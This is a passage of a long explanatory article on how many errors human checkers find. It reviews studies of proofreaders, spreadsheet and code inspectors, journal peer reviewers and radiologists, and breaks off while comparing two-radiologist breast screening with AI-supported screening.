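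Experiments have found both that familiarity with a text helps proofreaders and that it hurts them. The effect of predictability suggests that it should hurt, and writers tend to say the same about their own drafts. *Proofreading familiar text* (Levy and Begin, 1984) found that people detected errors faster and more accurately in passages they had read before. Levy and Begin concluded that familiarity made reading more efficient, which left more attention for the errors, and they found no sign that people skipped over the print or the meaning. Harris and Perfetti describe a later study in which familiarity made people less likely to detect errors. The researchers in that study thought the materials might explain the difference, because Levy's participants proofread the whole text they had studied, whereas their own saw only sentences taken from it.

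How people came to know the text also seems to matter. In further experiments that Harris and Perfetti summarise, people who had typed out a passage became better at spotting misspellings in it, but people who had used its information to write an essay did not. A possible explanation for these mixed results is that knowing the exact wording helps, while knowing the content mostly makes the words easier to predict. An author knows both, but none of these experiments tested people on their own drafts.

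### When grammar errors stand out more than misspellings

Spelling errors are not always the easiest to find, as they were in Shafto's ranking. Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen (2023), in *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, gave 211 Danish high school students two texts of roughly 700 and 800 words, with 100 errors between them, and asked them to underline every language error they noticed. The errors were of types that native speakers or learners of Danish naturally make. The students found 54% of the errors overall, including 71% of the word-order errors, 59% of the wrong verb forms and 55% of the mismatches of grammatical gender, but only 33% of the misspellings. They wrongly underlined 0.8% of the words.

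Ignorance of the rules explains few of the missed errors. In a quiz afterwards, students chose the wrong verb form in 1.5% of their answers, but they had overlooked 41% of the wrong verb forms in the texts.

Students noticed 50% of the errors that confused Danish verb forms pronounced alike, such as "køre" (to drive) and "kører" (drives), but 68% when the two forms sounded different. English also has words that sound alike, such as "to" and "too", and *What impacts success in proofreading?* (Mouthaan and Vitello, 2022) lists confusing them among the errors that proofreaders find harder to detect.

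Differences in the errors used largely explain why Søby and colleagues' results disagree with Shafto's. Søby and colleagues used misspellings that are common in Danish and mostly leave the pronunciation unchanged, such as a missing double consonant, which students noticed only 21% of the time. Shafto's misspellings included scrambled letters, as in "suonds", which look and sound wrong. The grammar errors also differed, as Shafto's included slips of punctuation and capitalisation, while the Danish study's included whole words in the wrong place. Søby and colleagues cite a French study that found both patterns, with readers noticing typos most often, grammar errors next, and misspellings that sound right least often.

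The Danish students were also supposed to skim as fast as they could and not go back, which probably lowered all their scores. Since the types of error differed in size and position, Søby and colleagues did not test the differences between the broad categories statistically. They suspect that frequency matters too, because readers may stop reacting to errors they see every day. In 71 school essays, they counted 1,099 misspellings and only 10 word-order errors. But the common errors also tend to sound right, so the study can't show how much each factor contributes.

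The categories "spelling" and "grammar" are therefore too broad to predict which errors a proofreader will miss. An error is easier to notice the further it departs from what the reader expects to see or hear. Meaning errors should then be the hardest to notice, as Shafto found, but the Danish texts contained no meaning errors to test.

### Professional readers

Professional editors processed errors more quickly than other people in a 2017 eye-tracking study summarised by Editing Research (2023). The best figures on how many errors professionals find come from Danish newspapers.

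In *Man or machine* (2024), Bick, Blom and colleagues had three language professionals check about 100,000 words of printed newspaper text from 1999 and the same amount from 2019. Two of them worked for the Danish Language Council, which sets the official spelling rules, and the third was a university researcher. They worked separately, and a rule-based spelling and grammar checker called DanProof went through the same texts. The group then discussed everything that any of the professionals or DanProof had flagged, and agreed on 520 errors for 1999 and 230 for 2019.

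Individual professionals found 46 to 57% of the errors in the 1999 texts and 36 to 44% in the 2019 texts. Both ranges are too high because the error counts leave out anything that all three professionals and the software missed. Of the items the professionals flagged, 88 to 100% were real errors. The software found more than 70% of the errors in both years but raised many more false alarms.

These texts were hard to proofread because their errors had already survived whatever checks the newspapers made before printing. By 2019 there was only about one error in every 430 words, and Bick and colleagues think that better spellcheckers had removed many of the easy ones. The experts may also have seen some of the errors they were counted as missing and accepted them as correct, since Danish spelling has many fine rules about hyphens and compound words, and even a specialist can be unsure of the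 official form. Still, the experts knew their task was to find errors, and each missed about half or more.

They also tended to find the same errors. If the errors had all been equally hard to find and the three had worked independently, 13% of the errors in the 1999 texts and 6% of those in the 2019 texts would have been found by all three. The actual figures were 18% and 15%.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

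Nobody can count the errors that every reader has missed, but in 1976 the mathematician George Pólya showed how to estimate their number from the lists that two proofreaders produce. The argument, which Futility Closet (2015) explains in plain language, starts with a text that has M errors. One reader finds each error with probability p, and the other with probability q. The first will find about A = pM errors and the second about B = qM. If they work independently, about C = pqM errors will appear on both lists. Then p and q cancel:

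AB / C ≈ (pM × qM) / (pqM) = M

Together the readers have found A + B − C different errors. Subtracting these from the total gives the number that remain:

AB/C − (A + B − C) = (A − C)(B − C) / C

Suppose one reader finds 30 errors and the other finds 24, with 20 in common. The estimate is 10 × 4 / 20 = 2 errors remaining. Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* derives the formula by treating the second reader's list as a test of the first reader, rather like a set of seeded errors. The first reader found 20 of the 24 errors on that list, or 83%. If 30 errors are 83% of the total, the total is 36, and the two readers have found 34 of them.

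This estimate predates Pólya. A journal editorial quoted in Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* traces it to a 1949 paper by Deming and Chandra Sekhar, and says that demographers use it to estimate vital events, such as births and deaths. The editorial also notes that the formula fails when the readers find no errors in common, because it then divides by zero. Pólya's argument was informal, and *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) supports it with a rigorous theorem.

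The formula's weak point is its assumption that a reader is equally likely to find every error. Tierney (1983) points out in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading* that most readers will spot "adn" or "hte" far more easily than a misspelling in the title of a German journal or a wrong cross-reference to an equation. Both readers therefore find mostly the easy errors, as the two auditors did with their invoices. This makes C too large, and because the formula divides by C, the estimate is too low.

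Shafto's detection rates, 76% for spelling errors and 39% for meaning errors, show how large the effect can be. If a text contains 100 errors of each kind, two readers with these rates would each find 115 errors, about 73 of them shared and 42 missed by the other reader. The formula estimates that 42 × 42 / 73, or about 24, errors remain, but the true number is about 43, of which 37 are meaning errors. Errors that neither reader could recognise don't affect A, B or C, so adding a hundred of them to the text would leave the estimate at 24.

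Tierney suggests sorting errors into types that are roughly equally hard to find and keeping a separate count for each. In the imaginary text, this would give exactly the right estimates, 6 spelling errors and 37 meaning errors. In real texts, some errors of the same type are harder to find than others, so the estimates would still be somewhat low.

For the real errors in the Danish newspapers, Pólya's formula would predict too few remaining errors. Bick and colleagues don't report how many errors each pair of professionals had in common, but the average can be worked out from their other percentages. In the 1999 texts, two typical professionals would each find about 263 of the 520 errors, with about 149 in common. From these figures, the formula would predict 87 remaining errors, but at least 143 remained. For the 2019 texts, it would predict about 49, but at least 90 remained.

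Tierney's warning matters more when a text is read many times. In one of Tierney's examples, a reader has, on average, a 75% chance of finding an error. Four readings would leave 0.4% of the errors if all were equally hard to find, but about 1.6% if their difficulty varied by a plausible amount.

Volunteers at Distributed Proofreaders, who check scanned books in successive rounds, looked for a rule to tell them when a page was finished. Their *Confidence in Page Algorithm* reports strong evidence that some errors are harder to find than others. People also found a smaller share of the errors on pages that had fewer of them. The volunteers suggested that the errors left on these pages may be the difficult ones, or that proofreaders may get bored when there is little to find. If boredom is part of the cause, they reasoned, planting extra errors in the text might help keep people alert.

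## Checking spreadsheets, program code and scientific papers

A wrong spreadsheet formula usually looks much like a right one. The program still displays a number, and only someone who works out what the number should be can tell that anything is wrong. Many errors in program code and research papers are similar, so checking for them is like looking for errors of meaning in prose, except that the checker must also follow arithmetic or logic.

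### Spreadsheets, cell by cell

People who inspect a spreadsheet cell by cell find about 60% of its errors on average, based on nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total (Panko, 2016, *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*). In an early experiment, 30 certified accountants and 30 business students checked six small spreadsheets with up to two planted errors in each. They found only about 55% of the errors, which the researchers considered simple and conspicuous (Galletta, Abraham and colleagues, 1993, *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance*).

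Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Aurigemma and Panko (2010) tested this in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, using mistakes that people had made by accident. Business students had built spreadsheets from a written description to project two years of income for a slow cooker manufacturer. The task had a known solution, so the researchers could locate every error. Other students each inspected one of 44 spreadsheets without knowing whether it contained any errors. They found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56%, which suggests that planting errors hasn't inflated the human detection rates by much.

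Planting errors for a test seems to inflate detection rates far more for software than for people. In an earlier study, four checking programs caught between 27% and 84% of planted errors. When Aurigemma and Panko's students ran two such programs on natural errors, the programs usefully flagged an error in only 5 of 970 opportunities. People who plant errors may tend to choose the kinds that software can recognise.

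Aurigemma and Panko divided the natural errors into planning errors, where the person had the wrong formula or number in mind, and execution errors, where the plan was right but the person entered it wrongly. Planning errors made up 84% of the total. The inspectors found 48% of the planning errors and 69% of the execution errors. There were only 16 execution errors, so this gap could easily be due to chance. A real difference is plausible, though, because an execution error often leaves a visible sign, such as a formula that differs from its neighbours, while someone with the wrong formula in mind can enter it consistently across a whole row.

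The differences between individual errors are larger still. In a 2004 experiment by Warren Anderson, which Aurigemma and Panko summarise, 65 people with an average of nearly seven years' spreadsheet experience looked for 15 planted errors. They found 37% on average. These are some of the errors:

| Planted error | Share of people who found it |
|---|---|
| A formula leaves out a variable | 58% |
| A sum includes extra cells | 57% |
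| Someone typed 25 instead of the cell name C25 | 55% |
| A formula adds where it should multiply | 38% |
| A mistyped number in the data | 32% |
| A number stored as text | 15% |
| A faulty lookup formula | 6% |
| A Y2K (two-digit year) problem | 2% |

Nobody found all of the errors, and at most 58% of the people found any single error. A number stored as text looks normal on the screen, which probably explains why so few people noticed it. Checking tools flagged that error 82% of the time, but never flagged the mistyped number.

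The results for typing errors conflict with a common summary of detection rates. Panko's 2008 review gives rough rates of 85 to 99% for slips such as typing or pointing to the wrong cell, 40 to 60% for wrong formulas and about 0% for errors in the overall model. Panko (2000) says more cautiously in *Spreadsheet Errors* that detection approaches 90% only for typing and pointing errors in short formulas. Anderson's participants did much worse on both typing errors in the table. A mistyped number in a column of data may look consistent with the numbers around it, in which case an inspector can find it only by checking the source. "Typing error" is therefore too broad a category to predict a detection rate, as "spelling error" was for proofreaders.

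### Errors of omission

Panko's "about 0%" applies mainly to omission errors, which are things the builder of a spreadsheet left out. An inspector who carefully examines every cell will not come across a missing cost, because no cell contains it.

In an experiment by Panko and Sprague, people calculated the cost of building a wall. The instructions stated that crews of two would work three eight-hour days. More than half of the errors were omissions, and almost all of those came from forgetting the crew size, the number of days or the hours per day. A formula that multiplies wages by hours and days looks complete. To notice that the crew size is missing, an inspector has to work out independently what the formula needs and compare that with what is on the sheet.

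In that experiment the inspector could consult the instructions, but often there are none. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) gives the example of a company with ten important cost items whose analyst forgets one. The sheet won't have a blank row for the tenth item, so only a person who knows the business can tell that nine is too few. An inspector who misunderstands the business in the same way as the analyst will miss the error too.

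Some omissions are easier to find. Anderson's participants found a missing variable more often than any other error, probably because other parts of the sheet showed that the formula needed it. Harris and Perfetti's readers found about half of the words missing from a biography, where the grammar revealed the gaps. Omissions are hardest to find when the remaining work is still consistent.

Omissions may also lower detection rates in practice, because they are common in real work and scarce in many experiments. They made up 31% of the errors in one of the experiments that Panko describes, and 53% in the wall task. Someone who found 60% of the other errors and none of the omissions would find 41% of all errors in the first case and 28% in the second. Those figures are probably too low, since the students who inspected natural errors found 56% of them, and some of those errors were probably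 omissions.

### What three people find between them

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 students look for eight planted errors in a spreadsheet, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%.

If their misses had been independent, three people who each found 63% would together have missed 0.37³, or 5%, of the errors, but Panko's groups missed 17%. The same shortfall appears in other experiments:

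| Material and study | One person | Three people, predicted | Three people, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet, Panko | 63% | 95% | 83% |
| Spreadsheet, Bishop and McDaid | 58% | 93% | 81% |
| Spreadsheet, Anderson | 37% | 75% | 66% |
| Program code, Johnson and Tjahjono | 23% | 54% | 44% |

In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008), 34 students worked alone, and the researchers then combined the results for every possible set of three. An error counted as found only if the student also corrected it. The sets of three found 81% of the errors, compared with a predicted 93%. Group dynamics can't explain the shortfall because the students never worked together, so the likely cause is that some errors were hard for everybody. The students corrected only 11% of the clerical errors, such as misspelled labels, and 63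 to 65% of every other type. Making the prediction separately for each type lowers it to 89%. The remaining gap must come mostly from differences in difficulty among errors of the same type.

The 66% for Anderson's experiment was calculated from the 15 individual detection rates, assuming that three people worked independently. It does not show how little extra people help with the hardest errors. The Y2K problem had a 2% detection rate, so 94% of such trios would still miss it.

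When groups met face to face in Panko's experiment, they found only errors that at least one member had already found alone, and one group missed an error that a member had found earlier. Combining members' findings helped most with the errors that were hardest for individuals to find, since detection rates for the easy ones had less room to improve.

### How a formal code inspection works

Programmers were working together in this way long before anyone ran experiments on spreadsheets. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a five-step inspection procedure that IBM had been using for several years. A team usually has four members: the program's designer, the person who wrote the code, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project.

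1. In the overview, the team learns what the program is for and how it works.
2. During preparation, each member studies the material alone, at roughly 125 lines of code an hour. The aim is to understand the program. Members also study which types of error recent inspections have found most often.
3. In the inspection meeting, one member, usually the coder, paraphrases the program aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. The others ask questions until they recognise an error. The moderator records it, and the team moves on without trying to solve it. The pace is about 150 lines an hour, and a session lasts no more than two hours, because teams find fewer errors after that.
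4. In the rework step, the designer or coder fixes the errors.
5. In the follow-up, the moderator makes sure that every fix is complete. If the changes affect more than 5% of the material, the whole team inspects everything again.

Some of these rules deal with omissions. Fagan's checklist for designs has a section headed "Missing", which prompts inspectors to check, for instance, whether the designer has defined every constant and stored every calculated value. In one of Fagan's projects, about half of the errors that inspectors found were logic errors, and most of those were missing logic, so inspectors using a structured search can evidently find at least some omissions.

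That project was a program of 4,439 statements at the insurance company Aetna. Inspections of its design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Later work found another 8 per thousand, and then neither the acceptance test nor six months of use revealed any more. Fagan therefore concludes that the inspections found 82% of the errors. In a systems programming project, they found about two thirds.

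These shares count only the errors that someone eventually found. If there were another 8 undiscovered errors per thousand statements, the Aetna figure would fall to 70%. Both figures combine two rounds of inspection, one of the design and one of the code. Fagan notes that in the systems project each round found less than two thirds of the errors on its own.

Teams find a smaller share of errors in experiments with planted errors than in Panko's reviews, where teams of professionals find 60 to 80%. In the study by Johnson and Tjahjono, which Panko summarises, the average team of three found 44% of the planted errors, and the best team found 63%. Part of the gap may be due to the professionals' greater skill and better preparation, but part is probably because their rates count only known errors.

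Fagan reported that teams find far more errors in the meeting than during preparation, but Panko's students, in the spreadsheet experiment, found all of theirs beforehand. Fagan's inspectors were told to spend the preparation time trying to understand the program, whereas Panko's students were told to look for errors. Independent work may be the better use of people's time. In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, Myers (1978) compared seven methods using 59 experienced professionals. In the most effective methods, two people tested the program separately and then pooled their findings.

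Reading speed seems to greatly affect how many errors inspectors find. In one set of industrial data that Panko cites, inspectors who covered 50 lines an hour found errors in 1.6% of lines, while those who covered 200 found them in 0.6%. But teams may also read faster when the code is simple and has fewer errors, so these figures don't prove that haste caused the whole drop. In a study by Weller, teams of three found 1.8 errors per hundred lines and teams of four found 2.8. If inspectors merely pool what they find, a fourth person as able as the other three can raise the number of errors found by a third at most, so an increase of more than half means that something else differed, such as the quality of the code or the way the larger teams worked.

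### How many faults one code reader finds

In the 2008 review, Panko says that individuals who inspect code find 40 to 60% of the errors, but Panko's 2016 paper gives a range of 20 to 40% and cites seven studies. Neither range covers the results of every experiment.

At the low end, Johnson and Tjahjono's inspectors found 23% of the planted errors. At the high end, the students who checked the simulated railway signalling program described earlier found 59%. One of the seven studies behind Panko's lower range, an experiment by Basili and Selby, has results that don't fit that range. *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies* (Basili, 1997) reports that the experiment's code readers correctly thought they had found about half of the faults.

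Those readers were 32 professional programmers, checking short programs of 145 to 365 lines with between 6 and 12 faults each. They used a technique called step-wise abstraction, in which a reader writes down what a few statements compute, combines that with the next few, and continues until they have a description of the whole program to compare with its specification. The reader therefore has to work out what the code does before deciding whether it is right. Each programmer also tested other programs by running them. They found more faults by reading than by either of the two testing methods, and more per hour. People who tested a program against its specification wrongly believed that they had found nearly all of its faults.

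Results from a live NASA project are consistent with a rate of half or less. Two developers read all the code, and Basili reports that only 26% of the faults were found by both. If that is a share of all the faults and the two were equally able, each found at most about 51%, because 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26. If it is a share only of the faults found by reading, each found at most about 41%. Both limits assume that all faults were equally hard to find, which is unlikely, so the true rate was probably lower.

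A single reader finds between 25 and 60% of the faults in a program, and about half when the program is short, the specification is clear and the reader has a systematic method. Software companies compensate by checking code repeatedly. According to Aurigemma and Panko, programmers leave faults in 2 to 5% of lines when they finish a unit of code, and companies reduce this to 0.1 or 0.2% by the time the product ships, after spending 30 to 40% of their development effort on inspection and testing. People rarely check spreadsheets this thoroughly. A faulty program often crashes, but a faulty spreadsheet usually just shows a wrong number, so its builder may never learn that it needed more checking.

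Even products from companies that test heavily contain many faults. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026) reported that Microsoft had fixed more flaws in that month than in any earlier full year, and that the company credited language models for the volume. This count gives no detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws Microsoft's earlier checks had removed or how many still remain.

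### Planted flaws in scientific manuscripts

Journals ask researchers in the same field to review a manuscript before publication. In three experiments at medical journals, reviewers received manuscripts with deliberately planted flaws. In all three, they mentioned about a third of the serious flaws or fewer.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that the BMJ had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers (*Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, 1998). The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses, or 25%. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking the reviewers to sign their reports changed that number significantly.

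For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a paper about an invented trial of a migraine drug and put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. About 200 reviewers for an emergency medicine journal found roughly 34% of the major errors and 23% of the minor ones. Most of the reviewers (68%) did not notice that the results failed to support the paper's conclusions.

Unlike spreadsheet inspectors, reviewers don't set out to list every flaw. Someone who has found two fatal problems may recommend rejection and stop there, in which case these rates would understate what the reviewer could have found. Baxt and colleagues' results suggest that stopping early is only part of the explanation. Reviewers who recommended rejection identified 39% of the major errors, while the 15 who recommended acceptance identified only 17%, even though they had found no fatal flaw that would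 have let them stop early.

Training peer reviewers helped very little. In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training. Everyone received the same three papers during the study, each with nine major errors. Across all groups, trained and untrained, reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They were best at noticing a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which medical researchers learn to look for.

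These rates are lower than those for spreadsheets and short programs, possibly because the tasks differ. A spreadsheet inspector can recalculate a cell and compare the answer, but a reviewer has to judge whether a paper's method could support its conclusion, often without the data. Many of the faults a reviewer needs to find are omissions, such as a missing comparison or analysis.

### Do volunteers understate what professionals can do?

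Many participants in these experiments were students, and most had less than an hour and nothing at stake. Professionals with more time and more to lose might find many more errors.

Bishop and McDaid's experiment provides the best support for this objection. Besides the 34 students, they tested 13 people who used spreadsheets in their work, mostly accountants. Both groups received the same three worksheets with 42 planted errors. The professionals corrected 72% of the errors and the students 58%, and the professionals finished sooner, in 28 minutes on average compared with 36. The gap was largest for errors that required some understanding:

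| Type of error | Professionals | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Broken company rules | 85% | 65% |
| Wrong formulas | 79% | 63% |
| Wrong data entries | 68% | 63% |
| Clerical errors | 17% | 11% |

What people find depends partly on what they think they are supposed to look for. Most of Bishop and McDaid's professionals thought clerical errors irrelevant, and their low scores for these errors don't reflect a lack of ability. In an earlier experiment with almost the same spreadsheet, the researchers told students that there might be spelling mistakes, and they found 66% of the clerical errors.

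Other studies show a smaller advantage for professionals, or none. In the experiment by Galletta and colleagues, accountants found slightly more errors than business students, and people with more spreadsheet experience worked faster but found no more errors. Bishop and McDaid point out that those participants had rated their own experience, which may have hidden a real difference. Anderson's participants, however, had used spreadsheets for years and found only 37% of the errors. Those errors were evidently harder to find than the ones in Bishop and McDaid's study, and the difficulty of the errors seems to affect the result more than who is looking for them.

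More time should help people who haven't yet looked at the whole spreadsheet. Bishop and McDaid recorded which cells each person selected and for how long, and the share of cells inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in errors corrected. More skilled people may also inspect more cells, so longer sessions might help less than that figure suggests.

Looking at the same cell again was less useful. One formula flagged spending above 7,000, but the limit on the sheet was 70,000. Nearly all the professionals checked that formula exactly twice, but only 38% corrected it, all on the first check. Among the students, 58% corrected it. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the logic at a glance and didn't look closely at the number.

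Professional inspections can take far longer than any of these sessions. In Panko's experience, inspecting a commercial spreadsheet takes a team of three to five people about 50 hours each. Such teams may well find more than 60 or 80% of the errors, but this can't be checked because the total number of errors in these real spreadsheets is unknown.

The reviewers in the medical experiments were professionals doing familiar work. One group in the study by Godlee and colleagues didn't know it was taking part in an experiment, and the researchers found no significant differences between the groups.

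Everyday conditions can also make people check less carefully than they do in an experiment. After code reading did well in the trial with 32 programmers, NASA's software group made it part of its normal process, but it hardly reduced defects. One suspected reason was that programmers were relying on later tests to catch what they missed. In another experiment that Basili describes, people who could not test the program afterwards read it more effectively than people who knew they could.

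## Reading medical images once and twice

An X-ray or scan stays on file, so colleagues can read it again years later and find what the first reader missed. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, notes that few other medical specialties can revisit their decisions like this. Radiologists have therefore studied their own errors more than most doctors have, but people often confuse two of the resulting figures, the roughly 30% of abnormal images that radiologists miss and the 3 to 5% of daily readings that they get wrong.

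### How both figures can be true

The 30% comes from L. Henry Garland, a California radiologist who published studies of readers' errors between 1949 and 1959. People still cite his studies well outside medicine. *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants* (Sanquist and Harrison, 2021), for example, reports his finding that experienced radiologists missed disease in 30% of the chest X-rays that showed it and saw disease in 2% of those that did not.

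If p is the share of images that are abnormal, a reader with those two rates has an error rate over all images of

0.30p + 0.02(1 − p)

As with the auditor's invoices, the overall rate depends heavily on the mix:

| Share of images that are abnormal | Misses per 1,000 images | False alarms per 1,000 images | Error rate over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 20 | 2.3% |
| 6% | 18 | 19 | 3.7% |
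| 10% | 30 | 18 | 4.8% |
| 50% | 150 | 10 | 16% |
| 100% | 300 | 0 | 30% |

In *Why Has Evidence of Error-Filled Diagnostic Medicine Not Led to Changes*, Shore (2007) discusses a review by the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who put the average error rate at 30% when every image in a study is abnormal and at 3.5 to 4% with an ordinary mix of normal and abnormal images. Garland's two rates would give Berlin's 3.5 to 4% if 5 to 7% of the images were abnormal.

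That is plausible for mass screening, but hospitals mostly X-ray people who are ill or injured, and far more than 7% of those images probably show an abnormality, so arithmetic alone doesn't reconcile the two figures. Everyday abnormalities may be easier to see than the ones researchers choose for a test. The everyday rates also count only the errors that a second radiologist notices. In one study that Brady lists, two observers seriously disagreed about 5 to 9% of emergency department X-rays, from which the researchers estimated that each observer made errors in 3 to 6%.

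When researchers look only at patients known to have a disease, error rates are again much higher. Brady cites a study in which radiologists missed 19% of cases of the most common type of lung cancer on chest X-rays, which delayed diagnosis by a median of 472 days. In studies of barium X-rays of the bowel, the average observer missed 30% of the visible lesions.

### Five experts and 1,256 chests

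Researchers discovered the scale of the problem while comparing types of X-ray image. Lysen, in *Errors and fallibility in radiology*, explains that after the Second World War, the US Veterans Administration wanted to know which type was best for finding tuberculosis. Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, analysed a comparison in which 1,256 people each had four types of image taken, and five experts separately read all the images.

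The type of image mattered much less than who read it. On the standard large film, one expert picked out 50 people as probably having tuberculosis and another picked out 100. The experts read these films again two to three months later. Of the films that one expert called positive on the second reading, that expert had passed 22% on the first.

Nobody knew who had the disease, so Yerushalmy counted a person as positive if at least 11 of the 20 readings were positive, which gave 62 people. Every reading was positive for 21 of them, whose lesions were presumably obvious. Yerushalmy estimated that a single reading had a 28% chance of missing each of the other 41. Over all 62 people, the experts missed 17%.

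This rate depends on how many positive readings Yerushalmy required to count someone as having signs of tuberculosis. Another 29 people had six to 10 positive readings, and Yerushalmy thought that some of them probably had signs too. If all 29 did, the experts missed 32%.

Most errors in radiology seem to be failures to notice an abnormality. Brady attributes 60 to 80% of errors to abnormalities that the radiologist never saw, sometimes because the search ended after a first finding. In the rest, the radiologist saw the abnormality but misjudged it. Search failures were also the main problem for the FAA's aircraft inspectors.

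### Cancers missed in breast screening

Breast screening provides better evidence than Yerushalmy had, because follow-up eventually reveals many of the misses. Women without symptoms have a breast X-ray, called a mammogram, every year or two, and radiologists recall those whose images look suspicious for more tests. Some of the women they don't recall are diagnosed with breast cancer before the next screening is due. These are interval cancers, and researchers use them as the count of misses:

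detection rate = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

(Medical researchers call this rate "sensitivity", which is different from the d′ of signal detection theory.)

By the usual estimate, screening misses 10 to 20% of breast cancers. That estimate has barely changed since the early 1990s, even though digital images have replaced film. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) cites 10 to 30%, and several of the European results below are near or above the top of that range.

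One reason is that better equipment doesn't remove the hardest cases. Chotai and colleagues describe cancers that blend into dense breast tissue, cancers with the smooth outline of a harmless lump, and slow-growing ones that look the same year after year. A mammogram normally includes two views of each breast, and 9 to 38% of cancers are visible in only one, which makes them easy to dismiss as overlapping tissue. Other interval cancers grow so quickly that there was nothing to see at the screening.

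Radiologists could also miss fewer cancers by lowering their criterion and recalling more women, but that soon becomes expensive. Where nine women in every 1,000 have cancer, raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point means recalling about 10 more healthy women per 1,000, which is more than the number of cancers there are to find. (Such rarity may itself make people miss more.)

American radiologists seem to lean towards recalling patients for more tests. According to BCSC's *Performance Measures*, a set of benchmarks for 2011 to 2021, 94% of radiologists using three-dimensional mammography had an acceptable detection rate, but only 72% had an acceptably low false alarm rate.

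### What a second reader adds

In 1950, Yerushalmy proposed having every X-ray read twice to reduce errors. Lysen found that few clinics did so at the time, probably because it could nearly double the work and raised awkward questions about who counted as an expert. The standard in breast screening is now two readers in Europe and one in the United States, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (2023).

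Programmes differ in whether the second radiologist sees the first one's opinion. They don't see it in blind reading, which makes it an independent double-check, but they do in informed reading, as in a primed double-check. When the two readers disagree, some programmes recall the woman, some have the readers discuss the case until they agree, and others ask a third reader to decide. Earlier studies cited in the same paper found that blind second readers recall more women and find more cancers than informed ones, and that using a third reader reduces recalls, with few cancers missed as a result.

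In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) measured what the second reader contributed to Dutch breast screening. They followed 99,013 consecutive mammograms for about two years. Thirteen radiologists worked in pairs, each reading without knowing the other's assessment, and the programme recalled every woman whom either reader flagged.

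| | First reader | Added by second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 612 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 |
| Healthy women recalled | 2,312 | 530 |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 21% | 13% |

The second reader increased the number of cancers found by 13% and the number of recalls by 21%. Each additional cancer meant recalling about six healthy women, compared with about four for each cancer the first reader found.

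Another 162 cancers appeared between screenings, and a separate check of the radiographers' opinions found six more, bringing the total to 866. One reader therefore found 71% of the cancers and two found 81%. The second reader found only 82 of the 250 cancers that the first had missed, or 33%. If all the cancers had been equally hard to find and the readers had missed them independently, two readers who each found 71% would have found 92% between them.

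The radiologists' opinions weren't completely independent, since both could see whether the radiographer who took the images would have recalled the woman. Coolen and colleagues also warn that radiologists might read differently without a second reader to rely on, so the 71% may be too low for someone working alone. NASA's programmers seem to have relied on later tests in a similar way. Some of the cancers that only the second reader found might never have caused harm or needed treatment. Of the invasive ones, 59% were of the least aggressive grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found.

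The gain has been smaller elsewhere. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (2009) calculated that if eight radiologists read in pairs and discussed their disagreements, the average detection rate would rise from 63.9 to 68.6%, and recalls from 1.24 to 1.36% of women. Two breast specialists accounted for 25 of the 37 additional cancers, so the benefit depended heavily on who the second reader was. Coolen and colleagues also cite work by Posso and others, who found no significant increase in cancers detected with a second reader.

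When readers discuss disputed cases, they spare many healthy women a recall, but they can also overrule a reader who was right. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, reviewed 815 disputed cases at a screening unit in Northern Ireland. The readers recalled 312 women, 40 of whom had cancer, and returned the other 503 to routine screening. Two earlier studies cited in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (2022) found that women dismissed after such discussions later had more interval cancers than women whom both readers had passed.

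A second reader who knows the first reader's conclusion may add little. In a Dutch and Belgian trial of lung cancer screening, experienced radiologists re-read the scans of 7,557 people, knowing what the first reader had concluded. Health Imaging's *Two heads not better than one* reports that this brought no benefit over a single reading. The trial doesn't show whether a blind second reading would have done better, but knowing the first result can lead a reader to repeat an earlier mistake. Sanquist and Harrison describe a crack in a reactor at the Palisades nuclear plant that grew for 12 years while inspectors kept relying on earlier reports, which had attributed the crack's signal to a harmless feature of the part's shape.

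### Two radiologists against radiologists with AI

If two people tend to miss the same cancers, a reader with different weaknesses could add more than another person would. The best test of this so far is a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026). Half of the women had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. For the other half, AI software assessed each mammogram, determined whether one radiologist or two should read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

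The rates for cancers found in the first row below follow from the detection rates and interval cancer rates that Gommers and colleagues report.

| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
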